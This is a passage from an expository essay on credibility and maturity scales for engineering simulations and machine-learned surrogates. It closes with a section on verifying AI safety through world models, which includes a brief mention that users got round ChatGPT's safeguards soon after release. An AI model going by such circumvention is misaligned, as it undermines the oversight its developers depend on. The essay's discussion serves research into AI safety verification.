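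One entry used the PCMM. Beghini and Hough (2016), in *ASME V&V challenge problem*, replaced the slow simulation with fast statistical approximations so that they could do more runs to calibrate the model and study its uncertainty. They then mapped their evidence onto the PCMM to assess how credible the model was. Hu's list doesn't show which team gave each answer. The prediction of zero may be Beghini and Hough's, because it is the only one listed with a credibility rating, but this is a guess.

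Hu and Orient created the experimental data with a hidden "truth model", a second simulation that stood in for reality. In one sense, then, the challenge had a "right" answer, although Hu told the community that it had none. Anyone with access to the truth model could in principle calculate how often the imaginary tanks really failed and see which group came closest. Hu's talk doesn't give that failure rate. *Summary of the 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop* (Schroeder, Hu and colleagues, 2016) discusses the five published responses and notes significant differences in how the teams approached every part of the work, from checking the code to estimating uncertainty.

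Even if the correct answer had been known, the contest would not have shown whether PCMM scores track accuracy. The other published entries did not set out to use the PCMM, so someone would have had to score every entry on the same scale. The contest does show how much the result depends on the team. Competent groups with the same model and data disagreed about the number and about whether they could give one at all.

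### Blind predictions of fracture

Another contest that year used a real experiment instead of a truth model. Ravi-Chandar, in *Summit on Predictive Modeling of Ductile Failure*, describes the second Sandia Fracture Challenge, issued in May 2014. It tested how well specialists in solid mechanics could predict the tearing of a structural alloy. They were given some basic test results to tune their models with. Fourteen teams submitted blind predictions, and Sandia ran the experiments.

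*The second Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Boyce, Kramer and colleagues, 2016) reports teams' predictions of how a titanium alloy sheet would tear under slow and fast loading. The sheet had an unusual arrangement of notches and holes, so it could tear in more than one way. Teams had to predict the path of the crack and the forces and displacements at which it formed. Boyce and colleagues found that teams were inconsistent in how they represented the way the sheet was held and pulled, and that they had trouble tuning their models to limited data. They also found that the fast test needed models that included the heat produced by the deforming metal.

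PCMM assessors look for weaknesses of this kind. A model that ignores the heating, for instance, should score lower on physics, because higher levels require models in which one physical process affects another. A careful assessor could therefore plausibly have picked out some of the weaker entries in advance.

But Boyce and colleagues identified the shortcomings after the experiments. People who know which predictions failed will look hardest for faults in those, and almost any simulation has some. An accurate entry might have had just as many. To rule this out, somebody would have had to score every entry before the experiments.

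### Studies of software and hardware maturity

Researchers have tested the older maturity scales against results, though the results were software defects, delays and costs instead of prediction errors.

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development*, studied 30 products from one large information technology company. Products developed under a more mature process, as graded by the Capability Maturity Model, had fewer defects for their size. A 1% improvement in maturity was associated with about a 1.6% improvement in quality. The mature processes required extra work but left fewer defects to fix, so development was slightly faster and took slightly less effort overall.

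This is encouraging, but the "1%" is questionable because maturity levels are ordinal, so relabelling them would change the figure. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The study also covers only one company, and its programmers, tools and managers may all have improved as its maturity level rose.

Agrawal and Chari (2007), in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, studied 37 projects from four organisations, all at level 5. They found that only the size of the software significantly affected the effort, time and number of defects, although earlier researchers had thought other factors important. On average, formulas based on size were off by about 12% for effort and time, and by about 49% for the number of defects.

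Agrawal and Chari conclude that one of the biggest benefits of high maturity is less variation between projects. If they are right, mature organisations should be better at predicting their own costs and schedules, which resembles calibration more than accuracy. But every project in the sample was at level 5, so the study can't show directly that less mature organisations are less predictable.

For hardware, *Assessments of Selected Major Weapon Programs* (GAO, 2006) compared weapons programmes by the maturity of their technologies at the start of development, as measured by readiness levels. Research and development costs grew by an average of about 5% in programmes that began with mature technologies and about 35% in those that began with immature ones.

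The difference is large, but GAO did not assign technologies to programmes at random. The most ambitious weapons tend to need the newest technologies and might have overrun anyway because they were hard to build. A manager who waited for a technology to mature might also have been more cautious in other decisions, including the original cost estimate.

Selection could distort a study of simulations in the opposite direction. Laboratories tend to spend the most on testing the simulations they worry about, which are often the hardest. Suppose ten easy simulations each score 1 and have errors of about 5%, while ten hard ones each score 2 and have errors of about 20%. A graph of all 20 would show larger errors at higher scores, even though the hard simulations might have been off by 40% without the extra work.

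A more basic reason the readiness result applies poorly to the PCMM is that a high readiness level already includes some evidence of success in a test, whereas a high PCMM score for validation doesn't.

The software result is a closer match, because both the Capability Maturity Model and the PCMM mainly grade the work people do. But testers and customers find software defects within weeks or months, so a company can see whether its new procedures are helping. A team that simulates a reactor accident may never learn whether its prediction was right, so a procedure that doesn't improve accuracy could stay in use for decades.

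### Reasons to score anyway

An assessment could be worth doing even if higher scores turn out not to mean more accurate predictions, because it shows a team what they haven't checked. Rider and colleagues compare this kind of work to an annual medical examination, which may tell people unpleasant things they didn't know about themselves.

They argue that people left to themselves concentrate on what they are good at or enjoy. One analyst will keep refining the mesh while another keeps improving the physics, whether or not the problem needs it. They also say that numerical error is usually much larger than people admit, and that much of the tuning in engineering models compensates for it. A team whose tuned model matches the data has no reason to suspect a problem. If the table has a row for solution verification, someone at least has to ask how large the numerical error is.

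Managers can then use the scores to decide where to spend money. Sandia's project on predicting when a punched metal plate fractures had a target of level 2 for every element, and solution verification and validation fell below it. Rider and colleagues also separate evidence about the code, which later projects can reuse, from evidence about one application, which each project must gather itself. A manager choosing between two gaps might therefore close the one in code verification first, since that work will benefit every project that uses the same features.

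All of this requires only that a low score usually marks something the team doesn't know, not that a high score means an accurate prediction. The claim about low scores is much weaker, and the definitions of the lower levels largely guarantee it.

### How scores can mislead

People may treat a high score as a reason to stop asking questions, even though a team can meet a level's requirements and still do the work badly. In the weld example, the team might take its range of weld strengths from three joints made by the factory's best welder. It would still earn a 1 for running many simulations with varied inputs, and the manager would be more confident but still badly informed. A blank row might have been safer, because the manager would have seen that something was missing.

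Once a project has a target score of 2, the team has a reason to do whatever earns a 2 with the least work. The target can also be met by lowering it. Rider and colleagues say that everyone involved must decide whether to accept a shortfall, in which case the required level comes down, or plan how to reduce it. Lack of money or time often makes accepting it the only practical option. Lowering the target openly is honest, but a table that compares only the final scores and targets will show the target as met whether the score rose or the target fell, so a manager should ask whether any targets have changed.

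Rider and colleagues thought that people should do rigorous analysis when lives are at stake, but that formally requiring it might not be the most productive way to get it. They wrote that poor simulation contributed to the Columbia accident, which prompted NASA's credibility scale, yet NASA did not seem to be enforcing the scale at the time.

Assessments also take time that could go into the simulation. Sandia's neutron tube team complained of "too much rigor for the intended use/value of this effort". If a team spends a month on meetings and paperwork instead of a better experiment, its scores might rise while its predictions end up less accurate than they could have been. Nobody has measured how often this happens, so the complaint is unproven, as are the benefits of assessment.

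### A study that would settle the matter

The contests in 2014 already had most of the ingredients for a proper test. What they lacked was a score for every team, fixed before anyone knew the answer. A study could supply this in five steps:

1. Several teams receive the same problem and the same data. Each predicts ten or more outputs and gives a 90% range for each.
2. Each team hands over its evidence, such as mesh studies and test reports, with the final predictions removed.
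3. At least two outside assessors score the evidence independently, and the organisers seal the scores.
4. A separate laboratory runs the experiments and reports its own measurement errors.
5. The organisers open the scores and compare them with both the errors and the ranges.

Assessors shouldn't see the predictions, because an implausible one may lead them to mark down the work behind it. Two assessors are needed because assessors can disagree, as some did in Sandia's pilots, and scores they disagree on can't closely track prediction errors. If the study found no link between scores and errors, the organisers would need to know whether the scale or the scoring was at fault.

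Since the scores are ordinal, the organisers should compare rankings to see whether teams with higher scores tended to have smaller errors. They should do this separately for each element, because code verification, for example, might matter much more than geometry. They should compare only teams that worked on the same problem, so that differences in difficulty don't distort the result.

Counting how often the measurements fall inside the ranges is not enough to judge calibration, because a team could always succeed by giving absurdly wide ranges. A standard penalty for 90% ranges deals with this:

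penalty = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the measurement falls outside it

Suppose three teams predict the temperature of a heated slab, and the measured value is 850 °C:

| Team's range | Width | Distance outside | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 to 820 °C | 40 | 30 | 640 |
| 760 to 870 °C | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| 400 to 1,200 °C | 800 | 0 | 800 |

The overconfident team and the team that gave a very wide range both score badly. With a multiplier of 20, a team gets its best average score by reporting the range it believes.

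The study would need more teams than either contest attracted. A correlation of 1 means that scores and accuracy rank the teams identically, and 0 means no relationship. The study would need about 29 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and about 85 teams for a correlation of 0.3. With the fracture challenge's fourteen teams, it would be likely to detect only a correlation of roughly 0.7 or more, and with six teams, only one above 0.9. A small contest that found no correlation would therefore be weak evidence that scores and accuracy are unrelated.

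A correlation alone would not show whether the PCMM work improved the predictions or whether good teams simply do both well. To test this, the organisers could give every team the same number of hours and require half the teams, chosen at random, to spend part of that time raising their weakest PCMM elements to an agreed level. The other teams could spend their hours as they liked. If the selected teams predicted better, the PCMM work would be the likely reason. If they predicted no better but had lower penalties, the work would have improved their calibration.

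Physical experiments are impractical for checking predictions of very rare events. At a failure probability of 0.0034, the organisers would have to load about 300 tanks to expect a single failure, and far more to tell 0.0034 from 0.0075. A hidden truth model like the one behind the 2014 tank problem can supply the exact probability at little cost. But the organisers decide what the model contains, so the teams never face a physical effect that nobody had thought of, and a good study would therefore use both kinds of test.

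Finding enough participants may be the hardest part. For *Analyst-to-Analyst Variability in Simulation-Based Prediction*, Glickman and Romero (2017) gave volunteers at Sandia a single test problem in engineering and statistics and interviewed them at several points to trace how their different judgements led to different answers. The volunteers took much longer than expected, and some were still working when the project ended. A study with 29 teams would be far larger. Adding the scoring to an already planned contest would be easier, with each team submitting its evidence along with its blind predictions. No single contest would have enough teams, but the organisers could combine the results of several.

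## Scoring machine-learned models of physical systems

Oberkampf and colleagues designed the PCMM for programs that solve equations. Engineers increasingly replace or correct such programs with models fitted to data, a practice they call scientific machine learning. One reason is that full simulations can take too much computing time. A designer who needs results for thousands of flight conditions may be unable to simulate each one in full, but can run a few simulations, train a neural network to imitate the results, and use the network for the rest. Engineers call this kind of fast imitation a surrogate.

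### A network that imitates a flow solver

Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, assessed a surrogate from start to finish. They studied air flowing past a standard wing profile, the NACA 0012, for which NASA has compiled experimental data. The quantities of interest were the lift and drag coefficients, which express the forces on the wing in a form that doesn't depend on its size or speed.

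They first ran a commercial flow solver at three Reynolds numbers (2, 6 and 8.95 million) and at angles of attack from −10 to 10 degrees. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. They then trained a neural network on the results. The network takes an angle of attack and a Reynolds number and returns the lift and drag almost instantly.

On simulation results held back from training, the network's typical error was under 0.0006 for the lift coefficient and about 0.0002 for drag. It was much less accurate when compared with experiments, with errors of up to 20% over most of the range and more where the lift was close to zero.

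Most of the difference came from the solver. When Kirsch and colleagues plotted the errors of the solver and the network together, the two curves nearly coincided. At some angles the network was closer to the measurements than the solver was, but only because its small deviations from the solver happened to be toward them. The network copies the solver very well, but the solver is only moderately accurate, so a manager who heard only about the first test would overestimate the network's accuracy.

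To estimate the uncertainty, they used the same ASME formula as the Gemma team and added a term for the network:

U = √(U²numerical + U²input + U²experimental + U²network)

Suppose that for drag the numerical uncertainty is 0.0010, the experimental uncertainty is 0.0002 and the network's uncertainty is 0.0005, ignoring input uncertainty. The total is then 0.0011, compared with 0.0010 for the solver alone. With figures like these, training the network better would hardly reduce the total, and the money would be better spent on improving the solver.

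The network's term is the weakest part of the method. Kirsch and colleagues trained the network 100 times and, at each angle, calculated the gap between the highest prediction and the average. Each angle had only three to seven predictions, and the gap will usually be larger with seven than with three, so the term depends partly on the number of predictions.

### The same network on the 2007 table

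Kirsch and colleagues drew on the PCMM but did not assign levels. By the 2007 descriptors, their network would score roughly as follows:

| Element | What an assessor would find | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | No wing shape, only two input numbers | 0 |
| Physics and material model fidelity | A curve fitted to the solver's results | 0 |
| Code verification | Widely used software, but no exact solution to test it against | 0 to 1 |
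| Solution verification | Trials of network size and training time | About 1 |
| Model validation | Measured errors for both outputs, but poorly known experimental uncertainty | 1 to 1.5 |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Variation between training runs, but fixed inputs to the solver | 0 to 1 |

A rough guess by an experienced engineer might not score much lower, yet the network is about as accurate as the solver it imitates.

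An assessor might give the network the solver's score for geometry instead of 0, because the wing's shape affected the training simulations. But the network can't make predictions for any other wing, whereas an engineer can give the solver a new shape.

**Physics.** Level 0 covers curve fits, and a neural network is a very flexible curve fit, so it would score 0 even if it matched every measurement exactly. That low score is a fair warning about using the network outside its training range. Kirsch and colleagues left out steeper angles partly because some of the simulations near 15 degrees did not converge. An engineer who runs the solver at 15 degrees may therefore see it fail, while the network will return a plausible number with no sign of a problem.

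Within the training range, the score of 0 is too low. Kirsch and colleagues' predictions at a Reynolds number of 4 million, where they had run no simulations, were about as accurate as their others. A single score can't describe a model that is reliable between its training points but unreliable beyond them.

**Code verification.** A team can put its training software under version control and test it regularly. But level 2 requires measured convergence rates, and the team can't measure these for a trained network, which has no grid to refine and no theoretical rate to match. The solver has both, so somebody still needs to verify it.

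**Solution verification.** The closest equivalent to a mesh study is varying the network's size and training time. Kirsch and colleagues found that two hidden layers of artificial neurons were much more accurate than one and that a third made little difference. Doubling the training from 5,000 passes through the data to 10,000 had a negligible effect. This resembles a mesh study in which the answer stops changing, but without a known convergence rate, nobody can use Richardson extrapolation to estimate the exact answer.

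A well-known theorem establishes that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes. Acquesta (2024), in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, a talk on Sandia's work, points out that this is not sufficient in practice. Training may fail to find a good network even if one exists, because it can get stuck on a solution that is merely better than its neighbours.

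The network also inherits the solver's numerical error. Kirsch and colleagues estimated that error from results on three meshes, with a safety factor that grows when the results don't converge as theory predicts. For example, if the drag changed by 0.0004 at the first refinement and 0.0001 at the second, as expected for their solver, the estimated uncertainty would be 0.00004. If it changed by 0.0001 both times, the error would show no sign of shrinking, and the estimate would rise to 0.0007. Kirsch and colleagues report that their two refinements changed the results by similar amounts, under 5% on average. They considered this good enough for demonstrating a procedure, but a network trained on such results will reproduce their error, and more training will only make it reproduce the error more closely.

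**Validation.** This row needs the least change, since a team can compare a network's predictions with experiments as it would a solver's. Acquesta lists validation and uncertainty quantification as the areas where existing methods transfer most readily. The term is harder to transfer, because machine-learning specialists sometimes use "validation" for tuning a model during development, on data set aside for the purpose. That adds a third meaning to the two that already confuse managers. It is weaker than the other two because the tuning data helped shape the model.

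**Uncertainty quantification.** Kirsch and colleagues did not vary the solver's inputs, such as the amount of turbulence in the incoming air, a limitation they say could have a significant effect. Their combined uncertainty was too narrow to cover most of the experimental data.

The table's largest gap is the lack of a row for training data. An ordinary simulation uses data mainly to set a few material properties and to test the result, whereas a network learns all of its behavior from data. Even the scale of the numbers can matter. The wing network predicted poorly until Kirsch and colleagues divided the Reynolds numbers by a million and multiplied the drag values by 100. They also wrote a datasheet describing their data, which would earn no credit under the 2007 table.

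### Sandia's replacement rows

Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021) describes a project to classify signals recorded from nuclear weapon components. Guided by the PCMM, the team examined the statistics of the training data and tried to separate unavoidable measurement noise from uncertainty that a better model could remove.

Sandia later rewrote the whole list of elements. The questions below come from Sandia National Laboratories' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate*, and the new elements line up with the old ones roughly like this:

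| 2007 element | New element | What the team has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Data representation | Are the data representative enough for training and testing? |
| Physics | Domain awareness | Which physical effects must the model preserve, and does it capture them? |
| Code verification | Code correctness | Can the team assure the quality of the software? |
| Solution verification | Explainability | Can the team explain the model's solutions to its customers? |
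| Validation | Validation | Do predictions agree with true values that the team did not use in training? |
| Uncertainty quantification | Uncertainty quantification | Which sources of uncertainty can the team reduce, and which can't it? |

Domain awareness is a clear improvement on the old physics row because a network can score on it. For example, the NACA 0012 profile is symmetrical, so it should produce no lift at zero degrees, and the lift at −5 degrees should be equal and opposite to the lift at 5 degrees. Nothing built into the network makes its predictions follow this pattern, but a tester can check whether they do, or a developer can build the symmetry in.

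The loss of solution verification is harder to defend. An explanation can help a customer understand why the network predicts more drag at a steeper angle, but it won't reveal that the training simulations used too coarse a mesh. Acquesta's version of the list combines code and solutions in one element and keeps explainability separate, which leaves a place to assess numerical error, though Acquesta calls the combined element one of the hardest to define.

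The new list also has to cover models that are only partly learned. Acquesta's main example is an epidemic model, a set of equations for how people move between groups such as infected and recovered. The equations leave out some of what happens in a real epidemic, so researchers add a neural network that learns the missing part from data. In COVID-19 work that Acquesta cites, researchers used this approach to estimate the effect of quarantine in different countries. Adding a network to the equations may be better than replacing them with one, because expert knowledge stays in the model.

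Such a correction can reduce the error from missing physics, but it adds uncertainties from the network's design, its fitted values and its numerical error, which the team has to combine with the uncertainty in the original equations. If the equations have the wrong recovery rate, the network can learn to compensate for that too, and the model will match past data for the wrong reason. Oberkampf and colleagues raised the same concern about models tuned to tests of a whole system.

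*Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning in a Manufacturing Process Application* (2021) presents a credibility framework for a learned model that chooses a process setting to maximise product quality, with an added physics-based adjustment.

### Levels for explanations

Sandia has published draft maturity levels for at least one of the new elements. *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, 2024) proposes four rows. A "black box" is a model whose workings people can't read directly. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole.

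| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Why use a black box and not something simpler?** | No answer needed | Partial answer | Answer | Rigorous answer |
| **Explanations** | None | Some, local or global | Local and global, applied and assessed | Local and global, comprehensively applied and assessed |
| **Review** | Judgement only | Informal, within the institution | Formal, by people outside the team | By people outside the institution |
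| **Assumptions that the model uses scientifically reasonable relationships** | The team relies on them | Many strong ones | Some | No significant ones |

The first row is the most useful. Goode and colleagues did not want to ban black boxes, but they require a team to justify using one. That would be a fair demand for the wing network, because lift changes fairly smoothly with angle in the range studied. A simple formula might do nearly as well, and a manager could check it by eye.

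The wording of the upper levels is vague. Assessors have to decide what makes an answer "rigorous" or an assessment "comprehensive", and Sandia's earlier pilots showed how much people can differ over such descriptors. Levels 0 and 1 are also hard to tell apart in the last row, because a team that makes many strong assumptions is relying on them.

Goode and colleagues acknowledge that explainability has no agreed standards. Specialists don't draw a firm line between an interpretable model and an explained one, the methods change quickly, and few researchers had worked on testing whether an explanation is right. This is a problem for the PCMM because it tells a team what requirements to meet but doesn't prescribe a method. That freedom works for mesh studies, since engineers broadly agree on what a good one looks like. With explanations, a team could try several methods and report the most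 reassuring result.

An explanation also only approximates the model, which is itself an approximation, so it has an error of its own. One common approach fits a simple formula to the network's predictions near a single point. Around 5 degrees, the formula might show that lift rises by about 0.1 per degree, which is accurate there but not near the angle where the airflow breaks away from the wing. In *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability*, a poster from March 2025, Goode, Acquesta and colleagues kept explanations as an element. They reported slowly growing interest in ways of assessing explanations and wanted to develop new methods themselves.

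Some people doubt that explanations deserve a row. Kirsch and colleagues cite the statistician Leo Breiman, who held that the goal of modelling is accurate prediction and that some of the best predictors are hard to interpret. Breiman's position is persuasive when a team can test a model thoroughly in the conditions where people will use it. But Acquesta says Sandia's work differs from industry's partly because its data are sparse and its models must predict beyond them. Good test results are not enough then, and someone has to argue that the model will keep working. An explanation can support that argument if it shows that the network relies on relationships that physicists would expect to persist.

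### Sixteen recommendations without levels

*Verification and validation for trustworthy scientific machine learning* (Jakeman et al., 2025) takes a looser approach. It has since been published in a journal, as GW Engineering announced in *New Research Outlines Recommendations for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2026). The paper makes 16 recommendations, not meant as a rigid checklist, under four headings: defining the problem, verification, validation, and building credibility continuously. Several would be familiar to PCMM users, such as choosing the quantities of interest carefully and quantifying prediction uncertainty. Others depart further from ordinary simulation practice.

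One is to state separately the ranges of conditions over which the team has verified, calibrated and validated the model, and the range over which people will use it. The wing network's training data run from −10 to 10 degrees, but the experimental data that Kirsch and colleagues used start at −4, so the network's predictions between −10 and −4 degrees have never been compared directly with measurements. An overall score would hide this gap. Because the wing is symmetrical, the measurements at positive angles provide indirect evidence, but only if someone has checked that the network respects the symmetry.

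The recommendations on verification replace the test of convergence rates with two others. The first is to test the code on idealised problems whose exact answers are known. For example, a team could train a network on temperatures from the heated slab formula and compare its predictions with the formula over the whole range of heating rates. Any error must come from the code, the design of the network, the training or too little data. This test is less precise than the convergence test, because a network's error can stop falling when the network is too small, even if the code has no bug.

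The second is to check the accuracy of solutions on realistic benchmarks, since success on an idealised problem doesn't guarantee success on a harder one. This requires suitable benchmarks, and *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (2026), a review of the field, says that a lack of standardised benchmarks and limited access to data and code have held it back. The review also warns that the uncertainty estimates built into some surrogates are not necessarily well calibrated, so a team can't simply accept the estimates its software reports.

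Jakeman and colleagues also recommend documenting the data's characteristics, their effect on the model and every processing step. The PCMM's argument for leaving documentation out of the score is weaker for learned models. If nobody recorded that the drag values had been multiplied by 100, a later user could misread every prediction. Without the original data, nobody could find out what range the network covers.

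Without levels, a manager can't easily compare two projects or set a target. But the field may be too young for levels. The descriptors in the 2007 table summarised decades of experience with simulation codes, and Sandia needed several more years to find out which of them people could interpret.

Worked examples would help, but few exist yet. In *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi extended their wing study to a much larger range of conditions and used a framework based on the PCMM to decide what to include. They compared the network's performance near the edges of its training data with its performance further inside. They also used the errors at points with experimental data to estimate the error elsewhere, and tested that estimate on points they had held back. The estimate gives the manager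 a predicted error for the condition that matters, which a maturity level cannot provide.

### Whether learned models need their own framework

Sandia's new list is based on the view that learned models are fundamentally different from simulations. A simulation starts from physics and uses data to adjust it, while a learned model depends mainly on the data. Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, first author on the safety case for models of boiling, disagrees that this difference calls for separate treatment. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, by Kaizer, proposes a framework for learned models that predict physical quantities, and argues that any framework good enough for them should work for physics-based models too.

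Kaizer treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which people know more than the current data reveal. Suppose two engineers have to predict the temperature of the heated slab at a heating rate of 3,500 units, but the experiments only go up to 3,000. One has fitted a curve to the experiments, and the other has used the heat equation. Both can cite the experiments as evidence, but the second can also cite everything physicists have learned about heat flow, which is a reason to expect the equation to keep working a little beyond the tested range. On this view, the two engineers need to establish the same things and differ only in how much evidence they start with.

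History gives Kaizer some support. Engineers have used data-driven models for more than a century, and the boiling models that the commission reviews are largely formulas fitted to experiments. Many physics-based programs also contain fitted parts. The flow solver behind the wing network, for example, has a turbulence model whose coefficients Kirsch and colleagues left at their default values.

A neural network has many more adjustable numbers than a traditional fitted formula. If its layers are fully connected, the wing network has about 37,000 for two inputs and two outputs, where an engineer's formula might have a dozen. A model that flexible could fit every training point and still be badly wrong between them, so testing on held-back data becomes essential. This flexibility changes how much weight each kind of evidence should carry, but it doesn't obviously require a different kind of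 framework.

Kaizer also argues that most frameworks collect what experts have learned from past mistakes, so they are themselves "data-driven" and may miss errors that nobody has met before. The developers of the PCMM, for example, had worked with simulation codes and left no place for training data. Kaizer starts instead from axioms, the basic truths that must hold for a credible model, and works out what follows from them. The assessor then considers whether the team has reasonably demonstrated each one.

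This should make gaps easier to spot, because anyone who thinks something is missing can look for the axiom it would violate. Experts will still have to judge what counts as a reasonable demonstration. A single framework for everything could also be too general to help with any particular model. Kaizer acknowledges this risk and tries to limit it by covering only predictions of physical values.

Kaizer chairs VVUQ 70, the ASME subcommittee on the subject, so these ideas may influence an eventual standard. The subcommittee recently made a credibility framework for learned models its priority. It does not appear to have published a standard yet, but ASME's *In-Person Committee Meeting Schedule* lists a four-hour meeting for it in May 2026.

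In 2022 Lavin and colleagues adapted an older scale, technology readiness levels, to machine learning. Their levels run from 0, for basic research, to 9, for a deployed system. A project can move back a level when it needs to, which suits software that developers keep retraining. But a readiness level describes how far a project has progressed, and Clay and colleagues had already found at Sandia that such a level means little for a simulation unless it is tied to a particular question.

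### The US drug regulator's draft

The US Food and Drug Administration has gone furthest towards applying a simulation framework to learned models in official decisions. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, including many that don't model a physical system. It sets out seven steps:

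1. Define the question.
2. Define the model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its role.

The first three steps, including the rating of model risk, draw on ASME's V&V 40 standard. FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants to use an AI model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. Nothing else informs the decision and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high. In the second, an AI system inspects images of vials to check that they contain the right volume of a drug. A wrong volume would also be serious, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from every batch.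 That lowers the model's influence, so the risk is medium.

FDA took the parts of V&V 40 that concern the decision, which apply equally well to a flow solver, a neural network or an expert's opinion. It left out the standard's list of evidence, which ASME had written for physics-based models. Instead, the fourth step has companies describe the model's design, how they trained it, and whether the data are relevant and reliable. In the dispute over separate frameworks, Kaizer may be right that one set of principles can cover both physics-based and machine-learned models, but in practice the detailed requirements have needed rewriting.

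The scheme has no maturity levels. FDA may request only minimal information about a low-risk model, and everything on its list or more about a high-risk one. The seventh step makes judging the model's adequacy part of the process, whereas the PCMM leaves that judgment to the decision maker.

The guidance is still a draft, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, which also lists principles from January 2026. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior staff had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. A final version may also have a different title, because an executive order now has federal agencies writing "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026).

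The draft addresses a problem that the PCMM barely had to consider. A learned model can get worse without anyone changing it, because the cases it is used on drift away from its training data. If the drug company starts recruiting older participants, a model trained on younger ones may wrongly predict who can be sent home. FDA therefore expects companies to keep checking some models for as long as they use them. A score for the drug model would need an expiry date, whereas a PCMM score for the heated slab stays valid until someone changes the code or the intended use.

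## Whether graded credibility could certify world models used to prove AI systems safe

Some researchers want mathematical proof that an AI system is safe before it acts. They can't prove this about the world directly, so they propose to prove it about a world model, which predicts how the system's actions will affect its surroundings. Someone must then decide whether the world model is good enough to rely on, and a credibility framework might help.

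### The proposal and its levels

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can find failures but can't rule out others. OpenAI's testers examined ChatGPT for months, for example, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The alternative that they propose has three parts:

- a world model
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
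- a verifier, which checks whether the AI system's output meets the specification in the world model, and produces a proof that other people can check

The verifier examines what the AI system proposes to do, so nobody needs to understand how the system works. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a chance of less than one in a million that a plan causes a blackout.

They grade world models on a scale from 0 to 5:

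| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned system that generates models of cause and effect, which people test by checking that it takes scientists' own models seriously |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect, perhaps drafted by AI, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that someone has proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
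| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

The levels are ordered by how much safety each kind of model would provide "if successfully implemented", so they don't measure the evidence that a particular model is right. A level 3 model could omit something that every expert overlooked, and a level 1 simulator could have an excellent test record. The scale has no equivalent of the PCMM rows that grade testing work.

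The scale is also hard to apply. Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers build by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. Few such models come with a proof from the laws of physics, so level 3 seems to fit them better.

Specifications have their own scale, from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a specification that captures everything people might want in any situation). Verifiers run from 0 to 10. The lower levels are kinds of testing, and strong guarantees need level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much it hasn't yet covered. At level 9, it proves an upper limit on the probability of failure. At level 10, people can read the proof, but even then it is only about the world model.

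### A correct proof about the wrong grid

Suppose an AI system controls a large battery on an island's power grid. The grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), and the specification is that the frequency must never fall below 49. If a generator fails, demand exceeds supply and the frequency starts to fall:

rate of fall = 50 × lost power / (2 × E)

E is the energy stored in the rotors of the generators that are still spinning. In the world model, E is 400 megajoules and the largest generator supplies 10 megawatts, so the frequency falls by 500/800 = 0.625 Hz per second. The battery takes one second to replace the lost power. The frequency therefore reaches a minimum of about 49.4 Hz, and the verifier proves that the specification holds.

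But the islanders have since installed solar panels, which have no rotors, and at midday half the old generators are off. E is then 200, so the frequency falls twice as fast and reaches 48.75 Hz before the battery responds. The proof contains no mistake, but it describes the grid as it was before the solar panels were installed.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, argued that if a safety proof relies on a world model, someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

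Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not physical objects. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, for instance, but they proved only that the program would run as designed. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so a perfect proof of the software would leave the other 80% of the risk.

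Dickson also took the proposal to promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on a British programme in this area, replied that it promises only a quantified risk. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the main objection, because a one-in-a-million risk calculated from a model with the wrong value of E is also wrong.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, gives a better answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The model doesn't have to be exact as long as the truth lies within the range it allows. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation. For the island, the model might only put E between 150 and 400. The proof then has to hold for the worst value, 150, at which the frequency drops by 1 Hz in 0.6 seconds, so the island needs a faster battery. In return, the guarantee still holds with the solar panels.

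Someone still has to justify the figure of 150. Ammann points out that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down. This helps a certifier, who can hardly challenge an assumption such as the 150 unless it is stated. The certifier's task is then clearly to judge the evidence for each assumption.

### Proofs became cheap, but evidence about the world did not

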